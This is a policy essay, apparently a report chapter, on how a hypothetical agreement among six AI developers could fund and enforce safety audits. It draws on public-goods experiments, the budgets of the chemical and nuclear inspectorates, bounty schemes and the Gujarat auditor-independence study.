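When the fund fines only free-riders, players do best to contribute to the project and let others pay for the fund. If the fund is the only form of punishment, only about one-seventh of players pay for it in the long run. When the fund also fines contributors who do not pay into it, nearly everyone ends up paying, and the fund replaces punishment by individual players.

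Collecting money for punishment in advance makes it possible to identify members who have not paid, even in a year without a breach. Without advance payment, nobody can tell which members would punish a cheat until someone cheats.

The result also depends on players being free to stay out. If everyone has to take part, free-riders take over. When players can opt out, they leave once free-riding has ruined the project, and those who later try again get another chance to establish a fund. This suits a voluntary agreement, but the model is deliberately simple and leaves out reputation, repeated dealings between the same players and who controls the enforcer.

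*An economic experiment reveals that humans prefer pool punishment* (Traulsen, Röhl and Milinski, 2012) tested the model on 20 groups of five people playing for real money. In each round a player could stay out and receive €0.40, or join and choose whether to contribute €0.50 to a pot. The experimenters multiplied the pot by 3.1 and divided it equally among those who had joined. Supporting the fund, which the players knew as the "police", cost another €0.50, paid before anyone saw who had contributed. Each payment added €1 to every free-rider's fine. After ten rounds, the fund also began to fine contributors who had not supported it.

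Eight of the groups could use both the fund and individual punishment. Once non-payers faced a fine, a majority of players supported the fund in 87.5 per cent of the last ten rounds, and individual punishment almost disappeared. Six other groups, which had only the fund, rarely supported it until non-payers faced a fine. A majority of players then usually did, but with so few groups this result was not statistically distinguishable from an even split.

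This stability was expensive for the players. In the groups that had only the fund, average earnings fell by about a third after fines for non-payers began. Traulsen and colleagues thought those groups would have done better to drop the fund and punish individually. But the fund's cost, which they had copied from the model, was very high. If everyone contributed and nobody paid for punishment, each player would earn €1.05 a round, and the fund took €0.50 of that. In the invented agreement, the $10 million fee is small compared with the $500 million that membership is worth. Kamei, Putterman and Tyran found in an experiment, reported in *Civic Engagement as a Second-Order Public Good*, that people keep supporting a system of sanctions when it costs little compared with the benefits.

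All these players were individuals spending small sums, and the experimenters had designed the fund and guaranteed that it would work. The six developers would have to negotiate their own fund. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the rules than about the amounts. On their evidence, an agreement should treat failure to pay for enforcement as a separate breach.

### Where the arithmetic may go wrong

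The $2 billion gain from skipping a safety test is the least certain number in the invented agreement. Nobody publishes this figure, and it depends on how close the company's rivals are. A month's lead may be worth very little in one year and decide who dominates the market in another. If the true gain were $5 billion, a $6 billion penalty would cost a cheating developer only about $2.3 billion more, on average, than an honest one, so cheating could still pay. A penalty that rises with the developer's earnings from the model would follow the gain more closely than a fixed sum, though it would miss advantages that bring in money only years later.

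The probability of detection is also hard to measure, because auditors know how many breaches they found but not how many they missed. A year without findings could mean that everyone complied or that the auditors looked in the wrong place. The parties might also disagree about the probability, and deterrence depends on how likely a developer thinks it is to be caught.

The formula treats a company as one person who bears both the gain and the loss, although Becker did not assume that offenders know everything or calculate instantly. The manager who decides to skip a test may get a bonus for the early release and work elsewhere by the time the company pays. To that manager, losing $5.3 billion of the shareholders' money may matter less than missing a deadline. A government may be divided in the same way if the ministry that cheats isn't the one that has to deal with the sanctions.

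A company also cannot pay more than it owns. If one of the six developers has only $3 billion, a $5.3 billion penalty can take no more than that, and cheating pays at the usual audit rate. The joint body could compensate by auditing that developer in roughly nine years out of ten instead of five. If the developer has less than about $2.6 billion, even an audit every year would not deter it, because the auditors miss too many breaches. A company close to bankruptcy is even harder to deter, since it would lose little by being caught and a successful breach might save it. Requiring a deposit guarantees that the money is there to collect, but only if the developer has enough to deposit.

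## Raise the money from the parties themselves

Every estimate of the chance of catching a cheat depends on the auditors being paid. Every party knows that if the money stops for six months, the audits will stop too.

The parties can supply the money in four ways. An international body can bill its members for fixed shares of its budget, known as assessed contributions. It can charge the party it inspects. It can collect a levy on an activity, such as a few pence on each tonne of oil a company receives. Or it can keep fines, perhaps sharing them with informers.

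| Source | Stability | Independence | Fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Fixed on paper, but members can pay a year late | One large payer can slow the inspectors by delaying | Shares usually follow wealth, whoever creates the danger |
| Charge on the inspected party | Good if somebody else holds the money | Poor if the inspected party can withhold it | Whoever made inspection necessary pays, but an honest declaration costs more |
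| Levy on activity | Good while the activity lasts | Good if there are many payers | Those who do most of the risky activity pay most |
| Fines and bounties | Poor, because compliance brings in nothing | Poor if the body that judges keeps the money | Only violators pay, apart from mistakes |

Donations are a weak substitute for any of these. Curl (2024) notes in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization* that more than 75 per cent of the World Health Organization's budget comes from voluntary contributions. Some observers thought it was slow to declare the coronavirus pandemic an emergency because it feared losing China's contributions. Curl argues that an AI body should be able to do its core work even if every voluntary contribution disappeared.

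### Governments pay their inspectors late

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out inspections under the treaty banning those weapons. The OPCW (2025) budgeted €82.9 million for 2026, of which members owed €80 million in assessed contributions. Thirty-two members were already in arrears, and the OPCW urged members to pay within 30 days of getting the bill.

The Reuters report *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) said in November 2026 that the OPCW was missing a quarter of that year's budget, largely because of the United States. Washington had paid only 20 per cent of its €17 million by October, according to an American weapons expert cited in *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Times of Israel, 2026). The unpaid €13.6 million would be about two-thirds of the shortfall,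 which the Russian state agency TASS put at roughly €20 million in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1 due to lack of* (2026).

By then the OPCW had spent its €8 million reserve. Its head, Sabrina Dallafior, told every division to pause operational work from 1 December. The pause covered deployments to Syria, where inspectors and the new authorities had found large quantities of chemical weapons that the Assad government never declared and were preparing to destroy them. Germany had given €1.4 million that month and Spain €350,000. But El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027* (2026) explains that both gifts were for particular purposes, such as Syria and training, so the OPCW could not use them to fill the gap in its general budget.

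Members had also cut inspections, approving 210 visits to chemical plants for 2026 instead of the usual 241. In *Administrative and Financial Matters*, a statement made before the vote, India objected that the same money could have paid for all 241.

The IAEA, the nuclear inspectorate, has a larger budget but similar trouble. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025) sets the regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, including €171.4 million for verification. Members rejected the agency's proposal to keep the budget in line with prices and instead froze it at the 2025 figure, 3.8 per cent a year below the proposal. Another €159.4 million of planned operations has no regular funding, so the agency has to look for donors.

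In May 2026, the EU (2026) complained that IAEA members still owed €124.2 million, nearly a third of what they should have paid for 2025. A month later, the EU responded to a warning from the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, that he could cover operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not yet paid for 2026. Grossi had given a similar warning in 2023, when members owed more than €200 million. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* quotes him as saying he would be unable to pay salaries "or for the lights".

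The agency was still working in September, but *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, by John Carlson and John Tilemann in The Korea Times, describes activities it had to reschedule or drop because it did not know when money would arrive. The United States and China together owe 45 per cent of the agency's budget. The only penalty for paying late is that a member loses its vote once it is more than two years behind. Carlson and Tilemann think this has prevented long defaults, but a government can still pay a year late every year and keep its vote.

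They call the delays "bullying behaviour". That may overstate the intent in the American case, because for decades the United States has usually paid such bills from a budget year that starts in October, about nine months after they are due. Late payment leaves the inspectors short of money whatever the intent. A government that wanted to weaken them could do so by paying late and blaming its treasury, without voting against any inspection.

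### Making the inspected party pay

After the First World War, the Allies sent commissions into Germany to check that it disarmed, and Article 207 of the Treaty of Versailles made Germany pay for their upkeep and work. The military commission stayed until January 1927 and supervised the destruction of millions of rifles and tens of thousands of guns. But German officers hid weapons, officials obstructed visits, and inspections largely stopped in 1923 after French and Belgian troops occupied the Ruhr. From 1925 the German army secretly trained pilots in the Soviet Union, where the commission had no right to go. Lack of money had little to do with the commission's departure, which came when the Allies wanted better relations with Germany and had tired of the quarrel.

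The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. A country that declares chemical weapons or the factories that made them pays for their destruction and for the inspectors who verify it. Eight countries declared stockpiles, totalling more than 72,000 tonnes, and by July 2023 the OPCW had confirmed that all of it was destroyed. With the stockpiles gone, the OPCW expected countries to pay it only €247,835 for these inspections in 2026, about 0.3 per cent of its budget, and some countries had not paid their earlier bills.

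This charge sensibly ends when the work it pays for ends, but it falls only on weapons a country admits to having. Syria paid nothing for the inspection of weapons it hid, though finding them was harder and more important than verifying the destruction of declared ones. When Syria gave up its declared stockpile in 2013 and 2014, other governments had to pay for much of the operation. The charge also gives a party a small extra reason to under-declare. If the six developers in the invented agreement paid a fee for every dangerous model they reported, they would save money by reporting fewer.

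Iraq is the most instructive case because the UN took the money before Iraq could withhold it. In 1991, after the Gulf War, the Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its long-range missiles, and made it liable for the full cost of the inspections. Iraq refused the first offer to sell oil under UN supervision, so for several years the inspectors relied on frozen Iraqi assets and on money and staff lent by governments. From December 1996, buyers of Iraqi oil paid into an account that the UN controlled, and 0.8 per cent of the revenue went to the weapons inspectors. Iraq sold about $64 billion of oil under this arrangement, so the inspectors' share was roughly half a billion dollars.

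The oil money also made the inspectors more independent. The first inspectorate relied on borrowed staff, and press reports revealed that American intelligence had used it to spy on Iraq. Its successor, UNMOVIC, created in December 1999, could use the oil money to hire its own staff.

UNMOVIC was well funded, but it then waited almost three years to begin inspections because Iraq would not let it in. Its predecessor had destroyed large stocks of chemical weapons, many missiles and a biological weapons factory, but had left Iraq in December 1998, just before American and British bombing. Iraq let no inspectors back until November 2002. Funding also did not ensure that governments would wait for the results. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003 while the inspectors were asking for more time, and later searches found no stockpiles of the kind Washington had alleged.

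The developers could set up the same kind of account without the coercion. If they pay their fees to a trustee before the year begins, none of them can stop an audit by delaying a payment. They would still need a separate clause that requires them to let auditors in.

### Levies on the activity that creates the risk

Companies that receive oil by sea pay for the international oil pollution compensation funds, which help people harmed by tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. Any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil in a year in a member state pays a fee for each tonne. The main fund, set up under a 1992 treaty, can raise the total compensation for one spill to as much as 203 million special drawing rights, a unit based on a basket of currencies. This fund and its predecessor have dealt with more than 150 spills.

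The fund bills the companies directly, so no finance ministry has to find the money and no parliament has to vote on it each year. Because many companies in many countries pay, no single company can stop the fund's work by refusing to pay. The amount per tonne rises after a bad spill and falls in quiet years.

The fund depends on governments to report which companies received how much oil, and some fail to do so, which lets their companies avoid paying. The fund has responded by withholding compensation due to public authorities in countries that are two or more years behind with their reports, but this affects only countries that have had a spill and are waiting for money. The bigger limitation for anyone designing an agreement is that the fund compensates victims and does not inspect tankers. Its record is evidence that an international body can collect a levy, but weaker evidence of how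 well a levy would support auditors who anger the people paying it.

Other bodies also charge according to activity. Curl notes that the International Maritime Organization assesses its members by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization by their share of trade. He likes these formulas because the members that benefit most pay most. For dangerous technology, the better reason may be that the parties doing most of the risky work create most of the need for audits.

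Regulators inside one country can do this more easily because they can compel payment. The US body that oversees auditors charges listed companies, and the EU charges very large online platforms for supervising them. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier AI that takes effect on 1 January 2027, appears to do the same. The amended act puts an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already charges banks and insurers for supervision. It provides for large frontier developers to pay proportional shares of the office's costs. Anyone borrowing the clause will need the text as amended in 2026, because the bill the legislature passed in 2025 had no such office.

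An AI levy could be based on revenue, spending or computing power. Revenue is the easiest to check but would miss a developer that trains a dangerous model years before selling anything. Computing power is most closely tied to the danger, but a developer might hide some of it. The levy would give developers little reason to hide anything at the rates an audit body needs. At 0.05 per cent, a developer that concealed $10 billion of spending would save $5 million. A developer that hides a data centre will do so for some other reason, and the levy would give auditors a second set of figures to help them detect it.

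### Fines dry up when the parties comply

Fines raise less money as an agreement gets better at deterring violations, although they seem the fairest source because the people who break the rules pay for catching them.

In the invented agreement, with its $5.3 billion penalty and 40 per cent yearly chance of catching a cheat, one developer that cheated every year would bring in about $2.1 billion a year on average, enough to run the joint body many times over. If all six developers complied and the auditors made no mistakes, the body would have no income and could not keep its auditors. The chance of detection would then fall, and cheating would become worthwhile again.

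Auditors' mistakes make this worse. If auditors had a 2 per cent chance of wrongly penalising each honest developer, six honest developers would together pay an average of about $630 million a year, though in 89 years out of 100 they would pay nothing. An audit body that depended on this money would have a reason to make more mistakes and to resist appeals.

The economist Robin Hanson, who wants fines to punish almost every crime, also warns in *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* against letting the people who set fines spend much of the proceeds. He thinks governments can keep those who set the fines separate from those who spend the money. The developers could do the same by barring the joint body from using fines for its running costs. Sharing the fines among the other five members would be no better, since each would gain about $1 billion from a rival's conviction. The money could instead go to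 victims or to public research.

### Fine-insured bounties

Hanson, in *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, proposes replacing most police detection with private bounty hunters. The system has three parts.

1. Everyone must carry insurance that covers large legal penalties, so there is always somebody able to pay.
2. Courts punish nearly every crime with a fine. Hanson would set it at the harm done, divided by the chance of catching the offender, plus the cost of enforcement.
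3. Anyone may collect evidence and bring a case. A hunter who wins a conviction gets a bounty, and one who loses gets nothing.

Hanson wrote about ordinary crime. A website called Extinction Bounties has applied the idea to AI, in the hope of turning every engineer, auditor and competitor into a possible informer. Extinction Bounties' *The Hook* calls this "self-financing enforcement" and predicts, without offering data, that bounty hunters would soon push detection close to 100 per cent.

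Insurance is supposed to keep money coming in when fines vanish, because clients pay premiums every year whether or not anybody breaks the rule. The insurer also has a reason to spend part of the premiums on watching its clients, since it pays when they are caught. Extinction Bounties gives the example of a $1,000 fine for littering, which an insurer can cover for $10 a year only if fewer than one customer in a hundred incurs it. The insurer will therefore try to find out who litters. A careless AI developer would likewise face a high premium or find no insurer.

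Premiums fill only part of the gap because they pay the insurers' own monitors, and the hunters still earn nothing when everyone complies. If the hunters give up, insurers have less to fear and can cut their monitoring too. An agreement could add a surcharge to each premium and give it to the auditors, but the surcharge would simply be a levy.

Insurance would also be expensive for the six developers. Each honest developer expects to lose about $105 million a year to mistaken penalties, so an insurer would have to charge at least that much. With only six clients, the insurer could not spread the risk of a $5.3 billion claim widely. If the policy covered the whole penalty, a developer would lose little by cheating unless the insurer monitored it closely or raised its premium afterwards. Many legal systems refuse to enforce insurance for deliberate wrongdoing.

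### Silence can be worth more than the bounty

A bounty hunter who finds a breach can sell the evidence to the offender. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* gives the example of a lab that faces a $50 million fine for secretly training a dangerous model. The bounty for reporting it is $10 million, so the lab offers the hunter $15 million to keep quiet. Any payment between $10 million and $50 million leaves both of them better off.

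Hanson thinks such deals are harder than they look, because another hunter may find the same evidence, the first may come back for more money, or the approach may be a trap to record a confession. Still, where the fine is more than about three times the bounty, he would ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers. But a hunter who saw a crime coming could then no longer warn the insurer, and would do better to wait for it to happen.

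In the invented agreement, a bounty of $100 million would be less than 2 per cent of the penalty, so a developer could bribe a witness with far more than the bounty and still save money. A larger bounty would narrow the gap but attract more speculative accusations. A violation is harder to keep secret when many people know about it. If 50 engineers know that a developer skipped its tests, the developer has to bribe all 50.

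The other main objection is that bounties would encourage false accusations. Extinction Bounties replies that baseless claims earn nothing because hunters get paid only after a conviction, but that holds only if the audits are accurate. Suppose an accusation triggers an audit, and audits wrongly condemn 4 per cent of honest developers, as assumed earlier. Accusing an innocent developer would then earn the accuser $4 million on average. A filing fee would discourage this, but it would also discourage an employee with real evidence and little money. It seems better to pay only for documents or testimony that auditors can confirm independently.

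Extinction Bounties itself describes over-deterrence as perhaps the biggest concern. If the rules are vague and the fines huge, researchers may avoid useful work, including safety research, because someone could report it as a violation.

### What American whistleblower awards have achieved

The closest large-scale test is the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator. In cases that bring in more than $1 million, whistleblowers can receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. *The SEC Whistleblower Program Is Dominating Regulatory Enforcement* reports payouts of $2 billion, including $279 million to one person. The SEC received about 3,000 tips in 2012, or about eight a day, and more than 50 a day by 2023.

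One of the essay's criticisms is that the extra tips have not led to more enforcement actions. The number of actions is a crude measure, since one good tip may expose a fraud that inspectors would never have found, and the size of the awards implies large recoveries. But the volume of tips is a burden. The SEC reports that it received about 25,000 tips in fiscal 2024, more than 14,000 of them from two people. The essay predicts that AI will make this worse by making plausible complaints easy to produce.

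The essay's biggest complaint is that exposing corporate wrongdoing has become a business, run by powerful firms whose interests differ from the government's. One law practice, led by a former SEC official, won about a fifth of all award money through 2022. Companies can file tips against competitors, and ransomware gangs have threatened to report their victims. The essay also raises the possibility, without giving an example, that a firm that finds a violation might offer to drop its research for a "kill fee", which is Hanson's blackmail problem again.

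For a drafter, the most important fact about the SEC programme is that the SEC still needs investigators to check the tips and lawyers to bring the cases, and the bounties do not pay for them. Their salaries come from a budget that Congress approves. The $279 million award was nearly a third of the enforcement division's yearly funding. Bounties can bring in evidence that auditors would miss, but the auditors need separate funding.

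### A budget for the six developers

Curl made an early attempt to estimate what an international AI body would cost by comparing the budgets of 20 existing organisations. He put the cost of enforcing standards at $50 million to $500 million a year. Audit fees would bring in only about $10 million, assuming about 45 companies each paid about $200,000.

These 2024 figures are rough, and the second is probably too low, since even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues priced would cost more than $200,000. Curl also doubted that money was the main obstacle to such a body, because a government that leads in AI has little reason to defer to it. That objection is weaker for an agreement among companies.

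So far, each developer in the invented agreement has paid $10 million a year. That would buy a thorough periodic audit, but the clause on cyberattack tests also requires auditors on site all year, computing power for thousands of test attempts, and a second team for doubtful results. A fuller budget, also invented, allows $30 million for auditing each developer, or $180 million in all. Another $20 million pays for shared work such as writing secret test tasks, hearing appeals and running the office, which brings the total to $200 million a year.

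If the six together spend $400 billion a year, this is 0.05 per cent of their spending. The average fee rises from $10 million to about $33 million, which reduces the yearly value of membership from $500 million to $477 million. The highest penalty an honest developer would accept falls from $25 billion to just under $24 billion, still far above the minimum needed to deter violations.

How to divide the bill is a harder question. The table compares three formulas for six invented developers of different sizes.

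| Yearly spending | Equal shares | 0.05% of spending | Own audit plus a share of common costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| $150 billion | $33.3 million | $75 million | $37.5 million |
| $100 billion | $33.3 million | $50 million | $35 million |
| $70 billion | $33.3 million | $35 million | $33.5 million |
| $40 billion | $33.3 million | $20 million | $32 million |
| $25 billion | $33.3 million | $12.5 million | $31.3 million |
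| $15 billion | $33.3 million | $7.5 million | $30.8 million |

Equal shares are simple but fall hardest on the smallest developer, which may decide to stay out. A levy on spending is easier for it to bear, but the largest developer would then supply 37.5 per cent of the budget, a much bigger share than the United States owes the OPCW, and could do more damage by paying late. A cap of 25 per cent looks like the best compromise. It would hold the two largest developers to $50 million each and raise the smallest one's bill only from $7.5 million to $10 million. Votes should not depend on payments, or the largest payers would control the auditors. Curl gives the example of CERN, the European physics laboratory, where each member has one vote whatever it pays.

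### Collect the money before the auditors need it

The OPCW's €8 million reserve equalled about five weeks of spending, and the missing payments were more than twice that amount. In May 2026, the EU supported a proposal to raise the IAEA's reserve to one-twelfth of its regular budget, or about €37 million. Members owed more than three times that. Both reserves are set by a rule of thumb based on the size of the budget, but the main risk is that one or two large payers will stop paying. The developers could instead hold enough to replace the two largest payers' contributions for a year. With the cap, that is $100 million, which they could pay once, on joining.

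An agreement also has to stop its members from taking the reserve back. The United Nations returns unspent money to members as a credit against future dues, even when the money went unspent only because other members paid late or not at all. According to PassBlue's *The UN Chief's Plan to Ease the Organization's Cash Crunch* (2026), the UN gave members credits equal to 9.3 per cent of its 2025 regular budget in 2026, and might have to return about $1.3 billion in 2027. The OPCW also receives some money too late to use, but its members agreed to put the €3.4 million left from 2023 into security, Syria and the general budget instead of taking it back. The six developers could adopt a standing rule that all unspent money goes to the reserve until it is full.

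Fixing payments for several years would protect auditors from an annual quarrel like the one in Congress over fuel oil for North Korea. Multi-year budgets alone have not protected the IAEA and the OPCW, which plan two years at a time, because their members still pay annually. The developers should fix the levy for five years and guarantee a minimum of $200 million, adjusted for auditors' wages. Otherwise a fall in AI spending would reduce funding for audits just when a struggling developer might be most tempted to skip its tests.

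The trustee should collect payments automatically, so that nobody would need to vote on whether to act against a powerful member. Each developer could pay quarterly in advance. If a payment is 30 days late, the trustee would take it from that developer's deposit, and the developer would then have 60 days to refill the deposit before losing the benefits of membership.

Governments are unlikely to give a trustee that much power over their money. A treaty could avoid some of this difficulty by billing companies directly, as the oil pollution fund does. Where governments do pay, Curl suggests that a body withhold something useful from late payers, such as its model evaluations or emergency help, while offering a payment plan to those that cannot afford the bill. CERN gave Greece similar relief in 2011, suspending its fees during the debt crisis without expelling it. The agreement should require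 a member to request relief before the payment is due and to open its accounts, so that a government that can pay but prefers not to cannot claim it.

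## Choose and pay auditors so that they report the truth

If a developer can choose its auditor and drop it the next year, even an auditor who is paid on time has a reason to keep the developer happy rather than report honestly. The best evidence of how much this matters, and of what helps, comes from factories in Gujarat, India.

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered highly polluting factories to have outside auditors measure their pollution every year. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the scheme. Each plant chose and paid an auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons and reported to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. Because the court foresaw a conflict of interest, audit teams needed technical degrees and had to renew their certification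 every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for inaccurate reports.

These safeguards did little. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but taking and analysing all the samples at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably skipping some of the measurements and making up the results. Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable.

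### The Gujarat experiment

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement on 473 plants in Gujarat's two largest industrial regions. They randomly assigned 233 plants to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010 and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform made four changes.

1. Assignment: the researchers gave each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
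2. Payment: auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, a common fund that kept them from depending on the plants they audited. The researchers raised the money.
3. Back-checks: engineering colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the plant.
4. Bonus: in the second year, the half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

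Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the old system, where auditors did not expect it. The auditors there had reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the back-checks found that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, in the top quarter of the legal range, compared with 19 per cent of the back-checks. An auditor who invents a reading has a reason to choose one that is within the limit but not suspiciously low.

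The table covers all the pollutants that the researchers compared.

| System | Readings within the limit, according to auditors | Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | Falsely reported as within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8% |
| Reformed | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4% |

The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The last column is a difference between two averages, in which opposite errors cancel out, so it does not show that every remaining auditor was honest. For soot and dust, auditors in the reformed system still reported 39 per cent of readings just below the limit, while the back-checks found 14 per cent in that range.

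Nine audit firms in 2009 and 15 in 2010 worked in both systems at once. The same firm reported more violations at plants assigned to it than at plants that had hired it, so the reform probably did not succeed only by attracting more honest firms.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the reformed group. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between plants.) Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, reports a 28 per cent fall in "air and water pollutants", which makes the evidence on air pollution seem stronger than it was. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system also increased the estimate. When Duflo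 and colleagues capped the highest readings, the overall fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because nearly all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, which mostly remained above the limit. The improvement is still valuable, since those plants do the most harm. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate a benefit of $7,300 per plant and a cost of $1,300, but warn that both figures rest on strong assumptions.

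### What the experiment cannot separate

All 233 plants got the whole package, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test the parts separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. An auditor who gets higher pay but whose work nobody checks can keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the plant. If auditors are back-checked but not randomly assigned, a reputation for leniency still brings them customers.

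Indirect evidence suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful. The pollution that auditors reported in the reformed group had been falling through 2009, then jumped at the start of 2010, when the bonus began. Nothing similar happened in the old system. However, something else that changed that January could have caused the jump. Auditors in the old system also became more accurate after a surprise back-check at one of their plants, perhaps because they realised it could happen again.

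The Gujarat regulator could punish plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of them at least once. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off a plant's power more than 70 per cent of the time. For readings up to one and a half times the limit, it did so less than 10 per cent of the time. This probably explains why the dirtiest plants cleaned up and the others did not. If nobody had acted on the more truthful reports, the plants would have had much less reason to change.

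The researchers also doubled government inspections at some plants, from about two a year to four, but this did less to reduce pollution than making the existing auditors tell the truth. According to preliminary results in a companion report, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues' *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), inspectors cited these plants for more violations, but their pollution did not fall significantly. The team reached a similar conclusion in its final analysis, published in 2018, and explained that inspectors had already been going to the worst polluters. The extra visits, made to plants at random, mostly found smaller violations that the regulator rarely punished.

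Gujarat adopted the reform across the state in 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so that neither plants nor officials can choose them, and plants pay a fixed price. Academic experts recheck the auditors' work, according to 3ie, which funded the evaluation. India's national government followed with the Environment Audit Rules of August 2025, which also assign registered auditors at random, according to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025). Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that unclear authority and limited transparency in the national rules could undermine the auditors' credibility. Duflo and colleagues warned that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors, and a permanent scheme gives them longer to do so than the two-year experiment did.

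### Certificates from auditors that the client hired

On 11 September 2012, a fire at the Ali Enterprises clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many inside. About three weeks earlier, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that covers health and safety. RINA had left the inspection to a local contractor. Factories that want an SA8000 certificate normally choose and pay the certifier.

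In 2020 a Pakistani court found that arsonists had started the fire after the owners refused to pay extortion money. An auditor could not have prevented the arson, but one who insisted on usable exits could have saved many lives. The case does not prove that the certifier slanted its report to please a client, because the inspectors may have been careless, or the managers may have unlocked the doors for a visit they knew was coming. A surprise back-check would have helped in either case.

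Enron, the American energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to figures cited by Brundage and colleagues. Andersen could have lost both contracts if it had audited Enron strictly. Its auditors also had to judge arrangements that its consultants had helped to design.

Credit rating agencies have the same conflict, because most are paid by the companies whose debt they rate. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave top ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed. One study that Duflo and colleagues cite provides better evidence than that scandal, because it compares two agencies' ratings of the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake.

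Concern for reputation does not reliably keep auditors honest when clients choose them. Defenders of client choice usually argue that an auditor will not risk its reputation, its main asset, for one client. Duflo and colleagues found some support for this even in Gujarat, where auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They also thought reputation would matter more in markets with a few large firms. But Andersen was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world, three agencies dominated credit ratings, and concern for reputation did not stop any of them from misreporting.

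### The American overseer of auditors

After Enron, Congress left companies free to choose their auditors but created a body to inspect the auditors' work. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit corporation supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Congress did not require companies to change auditors regularly, as three former heads of the SEC had wanted. It did limit the consulting that auditors could sell to the companies they audited, and it made independent directors, instead of managers, responsible for hiring auditors.

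Listed companies and brokers fund the PCAOB through a compulsory fee, which for companies depends on their market value. The board enforces payment by barring auditors from signing a clean opinion on the accounts of a company whose fee is overdue. A company that refused to pay would soon be in trouble with its investors, so the board avoids the long arguments over late payment that the chemical and nuclear inspectorates have.

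Every year, PCAOB inspectors visit firms that audit more than 100 listed companies. They visit smaller firms at least once every three years. They pick some of each firm's audits, read the files and question the staff. In 2024 they found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 39 per cent of the audits they examined, down from 46 per cent in 2023. These percentages overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors deliberately choose many of the riskiest ones. A company's accounts may also be correct even when its auditor gathered too little evidence.

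The best evidence for inspections comes from audit firms outside the United States. Foreign auditors of companies listed in New York are supposed to accept American inspectors, but for years some governments refused to let the inspectors in. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors in countries that allowed inspections with auditors in countries that did not. Auditors who faced inspection were more willing to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Governments did not decide at random whether to admit inspectors, so other differences between the countries may have mattered. Still, the result fits what happened in Gujarat and suggests that auditors take more care when someone may repeat their work.

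That threat works only if auditors don't know which work the inspectors will repeat. Between 2015 and 2017, employees of the PCAOB leaked lists of planned inspections to KPMG, one of the largest accounting firms, which had hired some of their former colleagues. KPMG staff used the lists to revise their audit files before the inspectors arrived. The firm paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 over this and other misconduct.

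A levy can stop companies from withholding an overseer's funding, but politicians and the officials who approve its budget can still weaken it. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work into the SEC. Supporters thought the two bodies duplicated each other, while opponents feared losing experienced inspectors and the agreements that let them work abroad. The Senate's parliamentarian ruled that the provision did not belong in a budget bill, and senators dropped it. The SEC, which appoints the PCAOB's board and approves its budget, then replaced the board's chair and cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget to about $362 million, from about $400 million the year before.

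### AI evaluators need the developer's money and its permission

Philanthropists and AI companies fund most outside evaluation of AI. AEF-1 already bars pay that depends on the result, but Brundage and colleagues think this is too weak on its own, because an auditor may still hope for another contract. Other professions limit how much of an auditor's income may come from one client, usually to 10 or 15 per cent. Such a limit would be hard to apply to frontier AI, because an auditor that worked equally for the six developers in the invented agreement, and for nobody else, would get about 17 per cent of its income from each.

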